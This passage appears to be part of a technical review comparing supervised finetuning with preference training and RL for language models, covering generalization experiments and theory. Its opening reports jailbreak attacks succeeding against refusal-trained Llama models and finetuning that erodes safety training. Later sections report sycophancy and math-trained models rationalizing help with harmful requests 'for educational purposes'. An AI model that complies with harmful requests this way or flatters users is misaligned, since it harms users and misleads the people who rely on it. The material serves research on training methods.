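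After preference training, Llama 2 refused nearly all direct requests, yet an attack succeeded with 40% of them. The personality statements had a large effect on Llama 3 and a small one on Llama 2. Adversarial training on harmful requests made Llama 2 almost impossible to attack but ruined it for ordinary use. These are small models from 2023 and 2024, and developers have since added other defenses, so the percentages don't apply to current products. The results do show that a low rate of harmful answers to direct requests is weak evidence of safety, whichever kind of training produced it.

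Later finetuning can also weaken refusals. One of Le and colleagues' test sets comes from *Fine-tuning aligned language models compromises safety, even when users do not intend to!*, a 2023 paper by Qi, Zeng and colleagues. The version of Llama 3 deliberately trained on reversed personality answers learned from just 66 statements, none of which mentioned a harmful act. The success rate of one attack rose from 26% to 38%, though results on the other attacks were mixed. Anyone who can finetune a model may therefore be able to remove some of its safety training, even if that training used preference data.

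### Sycophancy without preference training

Sycophancy is a tendency to agree with a user regardless of the truth. Le and colleagues cite 2022 research to support the view that reward models trained on subjective judgments can encourage it. This is plausible, because a judge with a mistaken belief may well prefer an answer that confirms it. If this were the only cause, a developer could avoid sycophancy by training on demonstrations alone.

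Models trained on demonstrations also go along with false claims, however. T0++ had no preference training, and it answered "yes" to the leading questions about the flat earth and vaccines. Bianchi and colleagues gave their models instructions with dangerous premises, such as one to explain why putting a potato in a car's exhaust pipe reduces pollution. The model trained only on Alpaca went along with such premises more often than the models with added safety examples. Its training offers a likely reason, since demonstrations that begin "Explain why" nearly always go on to explain. (Alpaca's answers came from an RLHF model, so this case is less clear-cut than T0++.)

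Going along with a false premise differs slightly from sycophancy. A direct test of sycophancy would ask the same question several times, with a different user opinion each time, and check whether the answer changed to match. The SFT loss favors agreement wherever the demonstrations agree with the user, so leaving out preference data would not be enough to prevent sycophancy. Better demonstrations might help. Bianchi and colleagues found that the more safety examples they added, the more often the model began its answer to a dangerous premise with "No" or an apology.

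## Tests on reworded and harder tasks

Users rarely send requests that match a model's training examples, so it matters how well each kind of training generalizes to unfamiliar requests. Many researchers think that reinforcement learning (RL) generalizes better than supervised finetuning (SFT). The best-known evidence for this view comes from *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025), whose title became its slogan. Later studies found that SFT's failures depended heavily on the demonstrations used for training. In all of these experiments, the RL rewards came from programs that checked answers, not from human preferences.

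### Cards and street directions

Chu and colleagues used two tasks. In the first, the model must combine the values of four playing cards to make 24, using each card once. In training, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10. In the test, they counted as 11, 12 and 13, and the prompt stated the new rule. Given an ace, a 3, a 6 and a king, (10 × 3 − 6) × 1 is correct under the training rule and (13 − 6 + 1) × 3 is correct under the test rule. In the second task, the model follows written directions through a city. In training, it learned to answer with compass directions, such as "northeast", and in the test it had to use relative ones, such as "slightly left".

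The researchers first gave an 11-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model some SFT on each task. They then trained one copy with more SFT on expert answers and another with PPO, using equal amounts of computation. The table shows results under the new rules. The card figures are the share of puzzles solved within five attempts, and the navigation figures are the share of steps that were correct.

| Task | Shared starting point | After more SFT | After RL |
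|---|---|---|---|
| Cards described in text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards shown as images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation described in text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation with street images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

RL gained only 3 to 11 points, so most of the gap between RL and SFT in navigation comes from SFT making the model worse. RL gained more when the rules stayed the same and only the images changed. Training with RL on New York streets raised the model's success rate on 18 routes in nine cities from 16.7% to 77.8%, while more SFT lowered it to 11.1%.

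Without any SFT beforehand, every RL run on the card task failed because the model's answers were too rambling for the program to reward. When the model could try each puzzle ten times and see the checker's response, RL added 6 points under the new rule, but with a single attempt it added only half a point.

Chu and colleagues tested whether more varied demonstrations would help SFT generalize. They trained a model on flawed attempts at the card task that included the checker's error messages, and it still got worse under the new rule. They concluded that memorization comes from SFT itself, not the data. But their training data varied only the attempts and kept the same rule in the prompt.

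### The fake environment

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, suspected that the unchanging prompt was the problem. If every training prompt states that kings count as 10, a model can reach a low loss without using that sentence, because only the cards vary.

They tested this on the card task and on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one bad push can make a puzzle unsolvable. Training used a six-by-six grid with one box and the commands Up, Down, Left and Right. A search algorithm supplied the correct moves. The test replaced the commands with new names, such as the numbers 1 to 4, and explained them in the prompt.

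After SFT, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 solved 98% of ordinary puzzles but none with renamed commands. The researchers tested whether it could no longer find the right moves or was giving them under the old names. They built a "fake environment" in which the prompt gave the new names but the scoring program accepted only the old ones. A model that used the new names as instructed would score zero. Qwen scored 93%, so it could still solve the puzzles but was using the old names.

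An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model behaved the same way on both tasks, scoring 90% in the fake version of Sokoban and 68% in the fake card game. Qwen fit this pattern less well on cards. It scored only 1% in the fake game and 23% when face cards really did count as 5, so ignoring the rule can't explain most of its card failures.

The researchers also tracked how often the answers used the new names or card values correctly, whether or not the answers solved the puzzle. The models usually used them correctly early in training, then mostly stopped. SFT on a fixed prompt had evidently weakened an ability the models started with.

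The prompts in Chu and colleagues' own test may also have been contradictory. The printed example for the new card rule counts face cards as 11 to 13 in one place and as 10 in another. But SFT still failed with Lin and colleagues' template, which states the new rule in both places, so contradictory prompts can't fully explain the failure.

### Varied prompts and worked reasoning

One remedy is to vary the instructions during training. For each Sokoban example, Lin and colleagues picked four random words as commands and explained them in the prompt. For the card game, they used several rules, such as counting all face cards as 8. They also tried demonstrations that work through the reasoning before giving the answer. The table shows success rates for Qwen.

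| Training | Sokoban as trained | Commands renamed as numbers | Larger grid, two boxes | Cards as trained | Face cards count as 5 | Face cards count as 11–13 | Five cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers | 98% | 0% | 19% | 61% | 23% | 6% | 0% |
| SFT on answers, varied prompts | 91% | 89% | 9% | 78% | 71% | 7% | 1% |
| SFT on reasoning | 100% | 80% | 28% | 95% | 90% | 86% | 26% |
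| SFT on reasoning, varied prompts | 100% | 98% | 40% | 96% | 93% | 89% | 29% |
| RL after brief SFT | 90% | 69% | 10% | 93% | 80% | 80% | 22% |

Varied prompts almost completely fixed the problem with renamed commands, and success in the fake environment fell to zero. Varied prompts did not help with harder puzzles, where worked reasoning helped much more.

Lin and colleagues' table only partly supports their claim that varied prompts resolve the instruction-following failures that Chu and colleagues reported. When face cards counted as 11 to 13, the rule Chu and colleagues tested, Qwen scored 7% with varied prompts alone. That rule also introduces numbers above 10, which the training examples never contained, so it tests arithmetic as well as attention to the prompt. Worked reasoning raised the score to 86% even with a fixed prompt.

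SFT with both changes beat RL on every test in the table, but the RL runs may have been weak. With Llama, RL solved only 43% of ordinary Sokoban puzzles, while the best SFT model solved 99%. RL beat SFT on Llama's five-card puzzles, 37% to 23%. Lin and colleagues tested only two tasks and two models, and they used these same tests to choose the best checkpoint to report for each method.

### Training for longer on better demonstrations

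In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) finetuned base models on 20,480 math problems with long worked reasoning, then tested whether the training transferred to coding, science and other tasks. After one pass through the data, they found the familiar pattern of large gains in math and weak or negative effects elsewhere, but they kept training for eight passes. The table gives averages over three runs with the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3.

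| Point in training | Competition math | Coding | Graduate-level science | Following precise instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 14.7% | 37.5% | 41.8% | 64.2% |
| A quarter of one pass | 24.3% | 15.5% | 29.3% | 35.6% |
| One pass | 48.3% | 42.0% | 46.1% | 58.2% |
| Eight passes | 66.0% | 54.5% | 63.4% | 68.4% |

Math training appeared to damage instruction following after one pass over the data, but to help slightly after all eight. During training, the average answer to a coding problem grew from about 800 tokens to 21,400 and then shrank to 12,600. Ren and colleagues think that models first imitate the length of the reasoning and only later learn to use it. Repetition seems to help with this. With the same number of training steps, eight passes over about 2,560 examples gave 61.7% on competition math, while one pass over the full set gave 48.0%.

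The answers used in training mattered as much as the training schedule. Ren and colleagues kept the same questions and changed only the answers. On coding, the 14-billion-parameter model scored 55.1% after training on long reasoning, 40.3% after training on final solutions alone, and 20.4% after training on short human-written solutions, some with missing steps. The base model scored 37.5%, so training on the short solutions made it much worse.

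Another version replaced the math problems with Countdown, a simple game of combining numbers to reach a target. This raised scores from 14.7% to 41.7% on competition math and from 37.5% to 43.8% on coding. The game teaches almost no mathematics, but its worked answers often involve trying an approach, checking it and backtracking, and those habits apparently transfer. However, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 gained little or got worse on every test, even with the full math data.

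Training on math with long reasoning also made all three models tested more likely to comply with harmful requests, although none of the training examples involved harm. Typically, the model's reasoning began with a warning and then justified helping "for educational purposes". A rule-based detector found this kind of rationalization in 6.3% of the base model's responses, 31.0% after training on solutions alone and 67.3% after training on long reasoning.

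Ren and colleagues also trained the same base model with RL, using the same problems and number of updates. SFT did better on all five reasoning tests, but results on general abilities were mixed. They don't claim that SFT is better in general, because the two methods used different amounts of computation and RL is sensitive to how developers set the reward.

### Matching RL's sampling budget

RL usually learns from more answers than SFT does. A common RL method, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), samples several answers to each problem and compares their rewards, while an SFT dataset often has only one per problem. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave SFT as many answers per problem as RL. They trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on about 17,400 math problems and averaged its scores on 12 tests outside math. The SFT answers came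 from Qwen3-14B, a stronger model, or from a copy of the base model that had already been trained with RL.

| Training | Average on 12 tests |
|---|---|
| None (base model) | 33.8 |
| RL, eight sampled answers per problem | 43.8 |
| SFT, one correct answer per problem, from Qwen3-14B | 34.9 |
| SFT, one correct answer per problem, from the RL-trained copy | 38.7 |
| SFT, one correct answer per problem, 70% from the RL-trained copy | 40.1 |
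| SFT, budget matched to RL, from Qwen3-14B | 36.7 |
| SFT, budget matched to RL, from the RL-trained copy | 43.7 |
| SFT, budget matched to RL, 90% from the RL-trained copy | 44.4 |

Hou and colleagues conclude that SFT can generalize better than RL. SFT's lead is 0.6 points, and each score has a standard error of about 0.4, so the difference could easily be due to chance. They trained each model only once. On a second base model, the best SFT mixture scored 42.6 and RL scored 42.5. These results are good evidence that SFT can match RL here, but weak evidence that it can do better.

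In the matched datasets, 71% of the answers were wrong. Hou and colleagues used two other models to check a sample of the wrong answers, and the models rated the intermediate steps mostly correct in 82% and 91% of cases. Replacing about 10,000 wrong answers with new correct ones didn't improve the average. Repeating a smaller set of distinct answers, with roughly the same amount of computation, lowered it.

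The researchers think larger datasets help because they include rarer ways of solving problems. They had a language model label the methods in each answer, such as the pigeonhole principle, and found 138. Training data with one answer per problem covered 101 of these methods adequately, and data with eight answers per problem covered 132. They also prove a version of this for a very simple model with $K$ correct methods per question. After SFT, the model is almost always right on new problems if the required method makes up at least $1/\log K$ of the training answers, but it is right at most half the time if that share is $1/K$ or less. RL rewards every correct method equally, so the model learns them all.

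Answ
 formatting may instead explain much of the original gap. Nearly three-quarters of RL's lead over SFT with one answer per problem came from two of the 12 tests, MMLU-Pro and a variant of it. MMLU-Pro's questions have ten options, so guessing should score about 10%, but SFT on Qwen3-14B's answers scored 1.1%. This suggests the model often failed to give its answer in a form the program could read. Training on one fixed answer format could well cause this, much as fixed command names did in Sokoban.

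*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) also looks to the data for an explanation, in models that handle images as well as text. Hou and colleagues summarize its argument as being that RL in effect selects problems of medium difficulty. GRPO's formula shows how this can happen. If a problem's sampled answers have rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the weight on answer $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

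When all eight answers to a problem are right or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from that problem. A model that solves a problem 95% of the time will get all eight answers right about 66% of the time, so the problem usually has no effect on RL training. At a 50% success rate, the answers are all right or all wrong less than 1% of the time. SFT developers can select problems in a similar way. When Hou and colleagues dropped the problems that the model had never solved during RL, SFT generalized better with about a third fewer examples.

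### Reasoning copied from RL-trained models

The experiments that favor SFT mostly used RL to produce the demonstrations. Lin and colleagues first trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 with RL on each task, then used its worked reasoning as demonstrations, keeping only the correct answers. They recommend SFT partly because it avoids RL's trial and error, but the model that produced their demonstrations had already gone through it. In Hou and colleagues' best mixture, 90% of the answers came from an RL-trained copy of the model, and without those answers SFT stayed 7 points behind RL.

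Ren and colleagues took their main demonstrations from Qwen3-32B, a model already trained to reason. They got similar results with answers from DeepSeek-R1, which learned to reason through RL. The only human-written solutions they used gave the worst results, but those were short and uneven, so the comparison doesn't show how well demonstrations would work if careful people wrote out all their reasoning.

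The finding about fixed prompts does not have this problem, because the Sokoban and card answers came from search programs, and varying the prompts enabled models to handle renamed commands without any RL. The evidence that SFT can match RL on harder tasks instead shows that a model can gain RL's benefits through imitation. That is still useful to a developer, who can run RL once and train many models on the results.

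### From checkable answers to human preferences

The RL in these experiments is on-policy, like RLHF. The results suggest that much of the advantage of on-policy training comes from the number and variety of answers it produces, which a developer can save and reuse as demonstrations.

These tests don't show whether comparisons contain information that demonstrations lack. A search program can write a perfect Sokoban demonstration, so a reward for solving the puzzle adds no information about what a good answer is. People's judgments of career advice may well add such information, since judging an answer is often easier than writing one. A reward model is also less reliable on unusual answers than a program that checks whether an equation equals 24, which could make RLHF generalize less well than RL did in these tests. In Kirk and colleagues' summarization experiment, performance on unfamiliar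 material dropped about as much with RLHF as with SFT.

The lesson about fixed prompts probably applies more directly to assistants. Their developers often write demonstrations from templates, and a model can do well in training without using an instruction that never changes. A company might train a model on thousands of conversations that all begin with the same rules for handling customers, then change one rule and find that the model still follows the old one. Adding conversations with different rules would take little effort and could be tried before collecting any preference data.

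## Theoretical arguments about what demonstrations can replace

Preference training often outperforms imitation in experiments, but experiments on particular datasets can't show whether it must. Theory can help establish what a model could learn from each kind of data under stated assumptions. One equivalence theorem for RLHF doesn't compare demonstrations with preferences, although it looks relevant.

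### When RLHF and direct training reach the same optimum

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, start from the puzzle of why a reward model would help in RLHF. The data-processing inequality is a theorem that processing data can lose information about its source but can't create any. The reward model's scores therefore contain nothing that wasn't already in people's comparisons or the base model, and generating new answers doesn't add any human judgments. So a developer should lose nothing by training the language model directly on the comparisons, as DPO does.

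They prove this under idealized assumptions. A language model can itself act as a judge if an answer's score is its log-probability, $r_\pi(y) = \log \pi(y \mid x)$. The Bradley–Terry model then predicts that people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability

$$\sigma\big(\log \pi(y_1 \mid x) - \log \pi(y_2 \mid x)\big) = \frac{\pi(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi(y_1 \mid x) + \pi(y_2 \mid x)}$$

Direct training selects the language model $\hat\pi$ whose predictions best fit the recorded choices. RLHF first selects the reward model $\hat r$ that best fits those choices, then trains a language model to maximize the average reward plus entropy, a measure of how varied its answers are. Entropy replaces the KL penalty here to simplify the proof.

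If the reward model can express exactly the same scoring functions as the language model, both methods minimize the same loss over the same set of functions. They therefore find the same function, and $\hat r = \log \hat\pi$. The reinforcement-learning step is optimal when each answer's probability is proportional to $e^{\hat r}$. Since $e^{\log \hat\pi} = \hat\pi$, this step produces the same model as direct training. In the earlier example with rewards of 2, 0 and −2, given enough comparisons, both methods assign the three answers probabilities of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02.

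The proof also assumes that training finds the exact optimum each time. Another theorem brings back the KL penalty and shows that RLHF and DPO then have the same optimum if the language model can represent the best possible solutions exactly.

Both theorems compare two ways of using preference data. They imply that a developer could do without the reward model, but not that the preference data is unnecessary.

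### Self-play on demonstrations

SPIN, a self-play method from 2024, creates preference pairs without a judge. It treats each demonstration as the preferred answer and the model's own answer to the same prompt as the rejected one, then trains the model on these pairs with DPO. The rejected answers seem to give the model examples of what to avoid, which SFT lacks.

In a simplified version of SPIN, where the loss is just the difference between the two scores, the rejected answers have no effect on average. The training signal from the model's own answers is

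$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_y \nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

because probabilities always sum to one. Penalizing every answer the model gives, in proportion to how often it gives it, doesn't favor any answer over another. What remains is the ordinary SFT update. This result needs no assumption about what the model can express.

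The actual SPIN loss is nonlinear and weights some pairs more than others, so the cancellation is not exact. But the theorem shows that including rejected answers in the data isn't enough to make them informative, because a person or system still has to identify which of the model's answers are bad.

### When judging is easy and producing is hard

Swamy and colleagues think DPO usually doesn't match RLHF in practice, despite the equivalence theorem, because judging answers can be easier to learn than producing them. They call this a generation-verification gap. For example, suppose a traveler has items weighing 3, 5, 7, 8 and 11 kg and wants to pack as much weight as the airline allows. The limit is 20 kg, but the model isn't given this number.

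To judge a packing, the model only has to add up the weights and know the limit. If the limit is a whole number from 1 to 32, five well-chosen comparisons are enough to find it, because each can halve the possibilities. Producing the best packing is harder. Starting with the heaviest item and adding whatever still fits gives 11 + 8 = 19 kg, but the best answer is 5 + 7 + 8 = 20 kg. Five items have only 32 possible packings, but 20 items have over a million, and every new set of items has a different best packing.

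A model that imitates good packings might learn to pack the heaviest items first, a rule that agrees with many demonstrations but fails on this one. To choose the first item correctly, it must in effect have worked out how the rest of the packing will go. A model that has learned to judge packings can instead try many of them for any new set of items and keep the best. This search takes computation but no further human data.

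This explains RLHF's advantage only if the rule behind people's judgments is simpler than the behavior that satisfies it, and if neural networks learn simple rules from fewer examples, which much research suggests they do. If both hold, the reward model finds a simple rule, and reinforcement learning searches only among language models that are optimal for some simple rule, whereas DPO has to search among all language models. Swamy and colleagues prove that DPO-style training would match RLHF if it could restrict its search in the same way, but they know of no convenient way to do that other than RLHF itself.

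### Testing the explanation on summaries

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* tests the idea on the Reddit summaries from OpenAI's 2020 project, using Pythia, a family of openly released base models. Each model first went through SFT on about 117,000 human-written summaries, then DPO on about 93,000 human comparisons. For the on-policy version, the model wrote 25 summaries of each post, a reward model trained on the same comparisons picked the best and the worst, and DPO used that pair. The loss and settings stayed the same, so only the data changed. A later version of the paper reports win rates against human-written summaries, as judged by GPT-4o.

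| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| SFT, then DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| SFT, then two passes of DPO | 52.2% | not reported |
| SFT, then on-policy DPO | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| SFT, then DPO, then on-policy DPO | 59.3% | 59.4% |

On-policy DPO beat ordinary DPO even though it used no new human judgments, but the first two rows matter more for the question of what demonstrations can replace. Most of the improvement over SFT came from adding the comparisons, before any on-policy training. The demonstrations were again Reddit users' own summaries, so better ones might have made that improvement smaller.

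Swamy and colleagues tested several other explanations for the on-policy advantage. A second pass of DPO didn't close the gap, so extra training alone can't explain it. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for on-policy training only raised the smaller model's win rate from 56.1% to 56.6%, so the amount of generated data doesn't seem to be the cause either. They also compared how well different judges predicted held-out human choices. A reward model with its own output layer gave the actual choices an average likelihood of 0.593, compared with 0.567 for a language model scoring answers by log-probability and 0.526 for DPO's built-in scores. These networks were almost identical and had trained on the same comparisons, so the separate reward model evidently learned the task more easily.

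If the explanation is right, the on-policy advantage should disappear when judging an output is as hard as producing it. Two such tasks were tested. The first was writing two-word summaries, which require hardly any planning. In the second, a summary's score was its ROUGE-L overlap with a reference summary that the model couldn't see. Judging a summary this way requires knowing the reference, and anyone who knows it can copy it.

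| Task, with the 1.4-billion-parameter model | DPO | DPO, then on-policy DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summaries, human comparisons | 49.7% | 59.3% |
| Ordinary summaries, GPT-4o's comparisons | 56.8% | 65.2% |
| Two-word summaries, GPT-4o's comparisons | 21.9% | 23.2% |
| Ordinary summaries, ROUGE-L comparisons (ROUGE-L score) | 0.354 | 0.352 |

The advantage nearly vanished on both tasks, as predicted. The second row is a control showing that GPT-4o's comparisons didn't remove the advantage by themselves. But the results could have other explanations. Sampling 25 two-word summaries probably yields many duplicates, which leaves the reward model little to choose from. In the ROUGE-L test, the reward model may have been too inaccurate to help.

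A further prediction is that the advantage should shrink as the number of comparisons grows, since DPO would learn the task fully with unlimited data. Instead, the gap stayed roughly constant as the amount of data varied. The paper suggests that summarization needs far more comparisons than were available. This is possible, but the prediction remains unconfirmed.

Other research also finds that separate reward models generalize better. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) reports that DPO's built-in scores consistently did worse than a separately trained reward model in tests on models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern, but presents evidence against the idea that a language model judges poorly because it must also be able to produce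 answers. It concludes that seemingly minor design choices can greatly affect how a reward model generalizes. The on-policy advantage therefore looks real, at least for summaries, but its cause is still disputed.

### Compounding errors

An older argument for RLHF is that imitation compounds its own errors, because an SFT model has to continue from its own mistakes. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a simple calculation. If a model makes an error on each token with probability $\epsilon$ and never recovers from its first error, the expected number of lost tokens in an answer of $H$ tokens is

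$$\sum_{t=1}^{H} \epsilon (1-\epsilon)^{t-1} (H - t + 1) \approx \frac{\epsilon H^2}{2} \quad \text{when } \epsilon H \text{ is small}$$

With an error rate of one in a thousand, the model loses about 5 tokens of a 100-token answer but 368 tokens of a 1,000-token answer. If it recovered immediately from each error, it would lose only one token in a thousand at either length.

Sun (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Era of LLMs*, attributes RLHF's advantage over SFT to training on the model's own attempts. In the classic theory, the errors of a model that only imitates can grow with the square of the text's length. If the model practices on its own attempts while an expert supplies the right next step, its errors grow in proportion to length. Language models can practice easily because appending a token to a text needs no robot or simulator. Sun therefore treats RLHF as the kind of practice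 that stops errors from compounding.

But RLHF doesn't meet the conditions of that theory. A reward model scores the finished answer, rather than an expert correcting the model's next token. The reward model was also trained on a fixed set of comparisons that may not include the model's unusual mistakes. Swamy and colleagues add that a language model can't delete tokens, so it can't learn to get back on course the way a driver can. This objection seems weaker for models that write out their reasoning, since they can correct an error in the next sentence.

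A stronger reply is that imitation may not compound errors. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) analyzed imitation with the log loss, which is the SFT loss. They count an answer as a complete failure from the first token where the model departs from the expert, so later errors can't make it worse. Up to that token the two texts are identical, so the chance of a departure is the same whether one follows the model's path or the expert's.

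For an expert who always gives the same answer to the same prompt, they prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$ the model's average score falls short of the expert's by at most

$$8R \cdot \frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of demonstrations, $R$ is the range of possible scores for a whole answer, and $|\Pi|$ is the number of models that training chooses among. The answer's length doesn't appear. The older calculation held the error rate per token fixed as answers got longer, but longer demonstrations also contain more tokens to learn from. If the error rate falls to one in ten thousand for 1,000-token answers, the model loses about 48 tokens, roughly the same share as for the short answers.

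The guarantee depends on the model using the same parameters at every position, as language models do. Otherwise, the quadratic growth can return. When experts vary their answers, as human writers do, the shortfall shrinks more slowly, with the square root of the number of demonstrations. Foster and colleagues found that error did not grow with length in tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game. Results from their small language-generation experiments were mostly similar, but less clear.

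Foster and colleagues also prove that having an expert correct the model's own attempts can't improve on this guarantee in general. Compounding error is therefore a weaker argument against demonstrations than it once seemed. The main gap in the reply is that it assumes the model can reproduce the expert exactly. A small network can't fully imitate a skilled writer, and Foster and colleagues acknowledge that on-policy practice may help in such cases. The Pythia results suggest how large the shortfall can be, since the SFT models won only 26% to 31% of comparisons with the human summaries, while a perfect imitator would win about half.

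### Recognizing answers that nobody could write

A model trained by imitation is trained to match the people who wrote the demonstrations, so their skill seems to limit how well it can write. Training on preferences doesn't have this limit, because people can recognize better answers than they can write. A model trained on many choices between poems could end up writing better poems than any of the people who made those choices. In a modest example of this, GPT-4o preferred the best Pythia models' summaries to the human-written ones about 60% of the time.

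A model trained only to imitate people can outperform them when they make different mistakes. Suppose ten people each solve the same ten-step problem and each gets a different step wrong. Every solution is wrong, but nine of the ten people get each step right. A model that learns these proportions and always takes the most common step will solve the whole problem. This doesn't help when the people share a weakness, such as writing dull openings.

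Developers can also raise the limit by keeping only the best of several drafts or by copying a strong model's answers, but such demonstrations usually reflect someone's preferences.

The argument for preferences also depends on judges being able to recognize the better answer. Most people can tell that a joke is funny, but few can tell which of two unfamiliar legal analyses is correct. Judges who can't tell may choose the more fluent answer, and preference training would then reward fluency. A demonstration by a competent lawyer could easily be more useful than a thousand comparisons by people who know no law. Preferences therefore have the clearest advantage where good answers are hard to write but easy to recognize.

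### Facts the model does not know

Demonstrations may also teach a model to assert things it doesn't know. Suppose a prompt asks when a small town's library opened, and a careful writer looks it up and answers "1911". If the base model learned this date in pretraining, SFT teaches it to share what it knows, but if it didn't, SFT trains it to state a date it doesn't know. After many such examples, it may learn to give a specific date whether or not it knows the right one. The writer can't see whether the model knows the date, and writing "I don't know" instead could cause the opposite problem by teaching a model that does know it to withhold it.

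Reinforcement learning avoids this problem in principle, because it scores the model's own answers. Suppose a correct date earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong date loses 3. A guess that is correct with probability $p$ then earns on average

$$p - 3(1-p) = 4p - 3$$

which is positive only when $p$ is above 0.75. Training would favor guessing when the model is usually right and admitting ignorance otherwise, and nobody would have to find out in advance which facts it knows.

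A developer can get a similar effect with demonstrations by testing the model first. They could ask it each question 20 times, then use the correct date as the demonstration if at least 15 answers are right and "I don't know" otherwise. SFT on these examples teaches roughly the same rule. This method requires a way to check answers but no preference data. However, the demonstrations fit only the model they were made for, so a collection written for general use can't match what each model knows.

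Ordinary preference data may not solve the problem either. A judge who doesn't know when the library opened may well prefer a confident wrong date to an admission of ignorance. The scoring rule above works only if someone checks the facts and penalizes errors heavily.

The evidence from InstructGPT doesn't fit the argument neatly. On TruthfulQA, training on demonstrations seems to have made GPT-3 say less, whereas the argument implies that it should have made the model falsely confident. But TruthfulQA tests common misconceptions, and a better test would use obscure facts that the experimenters know the model hasn't learned.

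### SFT as a lower bound on reinforcement learning

Some theoretical results favor demonstrations more directly. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, show that SFT on selected answers raises a lower bound on the reward that reinforcement learning maximizes. Suppose a good answer earns 1 and any other answer earns 0. The average reward $J$ is then the probability that the model gives a good answer. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) sets out the proof, which rewrites this probability in terms of answers from a reference model and then uses the fact that $u \ge 1 + \log u$ for any positive number $u$:

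$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\, \mathbb{1}[y \text{ is good}]\right] \ge \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[\left(1 + \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right) \mathbb{1}[y \text{ is good}]\right]$$

Training can change only one term on the right-hand side, the average log-probability of the good answers. SFT increases this term, so lowering the SFT loss raises a lower bound on the reward.

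The lower bound can be far below the true reward. In the three-answer example, the starting model gives the good answer with probability 0.2, and the bound is also 0.2. When training has raised that probability to 0.73, the bound is only 0.46, and at a probability of 1 it is 0.52. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) also notes that the bound loosens as the model moves away from the reference model. To bring the loss closer to the true reward, Qin and Springenberg weight each demonstration by how much more likely it has become. A model trained this way scored 66.7% on AIME 2024, a set of competition math problems, and they describe their method as competitive with more advanced reinforcement-learning algorithms.

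This result depends on curation, because the reward comes from someone selecting good answers for the dataset. The proof also gives mediocre and harmful answers the same reward, 0. Qin and Springenberg extend the method to data with quality scores, but a judge still has to supply those scores.

*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) points out that training without bad answers keeps a model close to whatever produced its data, which limits how far it can improve before a developer has to collect new answers. Repeated rounds of sampling and selection, as in SuperHF, get around this limit but require a judge in every round.

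*GFT* (2026) rewrites the SFT update as a reinforcement-learning update, as Jiang and colleagues did. The two match only if the reward for a demonstrated answer is divided by the model's current probability of giving that answer. An answer the model would give once in a thousand tries therefore counts a thousand times as much as it would from the reward alone. SFT and reinforcement learning may share a mathematical form and still behave very differently on unlikely answers.

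### Rewards taken from demonstrations

Demonstrations can contain more information than imitation extracts from them. In the suitcase example, a single demonstration reveals the weight limit. The expert packed 5 + 7 + 8 = 20 kg and passed up 3 + 7 + 11 = 21 kg, so if the expert always takes as much as possible, the limit must be 20 kg. A model that infers this limit can pack any other suitcase by trying combinations, without any comparisons. Inferring a reward from expert behavior in this way is called inverse reinforcement learning. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports that this approach preserved more variety than ordinary SFT while maximizing task performance, using the same fixed set of demonstrations.

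Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Rewarding PPO*, use a simpler reward. They finetune a base model on demonstrations and then score any answer by how much more likely that training has made it:

$$\tilde r(x, y) = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)}$$

PPO then trains the SFT model to produce answers that score highly. The reward needs no preference data and works on prompts without demonstrations.

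The formula for the RLHF optimum implies that PPO with this reward would gain nothing if it used the base model as its reference and $\beta = 1$, because the optimum would be the SFT model itself. With the SFT model as the reference, the optimum moves the probabilities further in the direction SFT moved them. In the three-answer example, SFT changed the probabilities from 0.20, 0.50 and 0.30 to 0.73, 0.17 and 0.10, and this method would change them to 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01. The good answer becomes more likely, but the ratio of mediocre to harmful answers stays the same because SFT hadn't changed it. The reward can amplify what the model learned from the demonstrations, but it adds no new information about how the other answers compare.

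Zhang and colleagues tested the method on the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, using about 326,000 demonstrations and, for PPO, prompts from a separate dataset. They measured win rates on AlpacaEval, with and without a correction for answer length.

| Training | Precise instructions | Grade-school math | Win rate | Win rate, corrected for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, two passes | 42.5% | 46.5% | 4.6% | 9.0% |
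| SFT, six passes | 39.2% | 29.0% | 5.0% | 9.8% |
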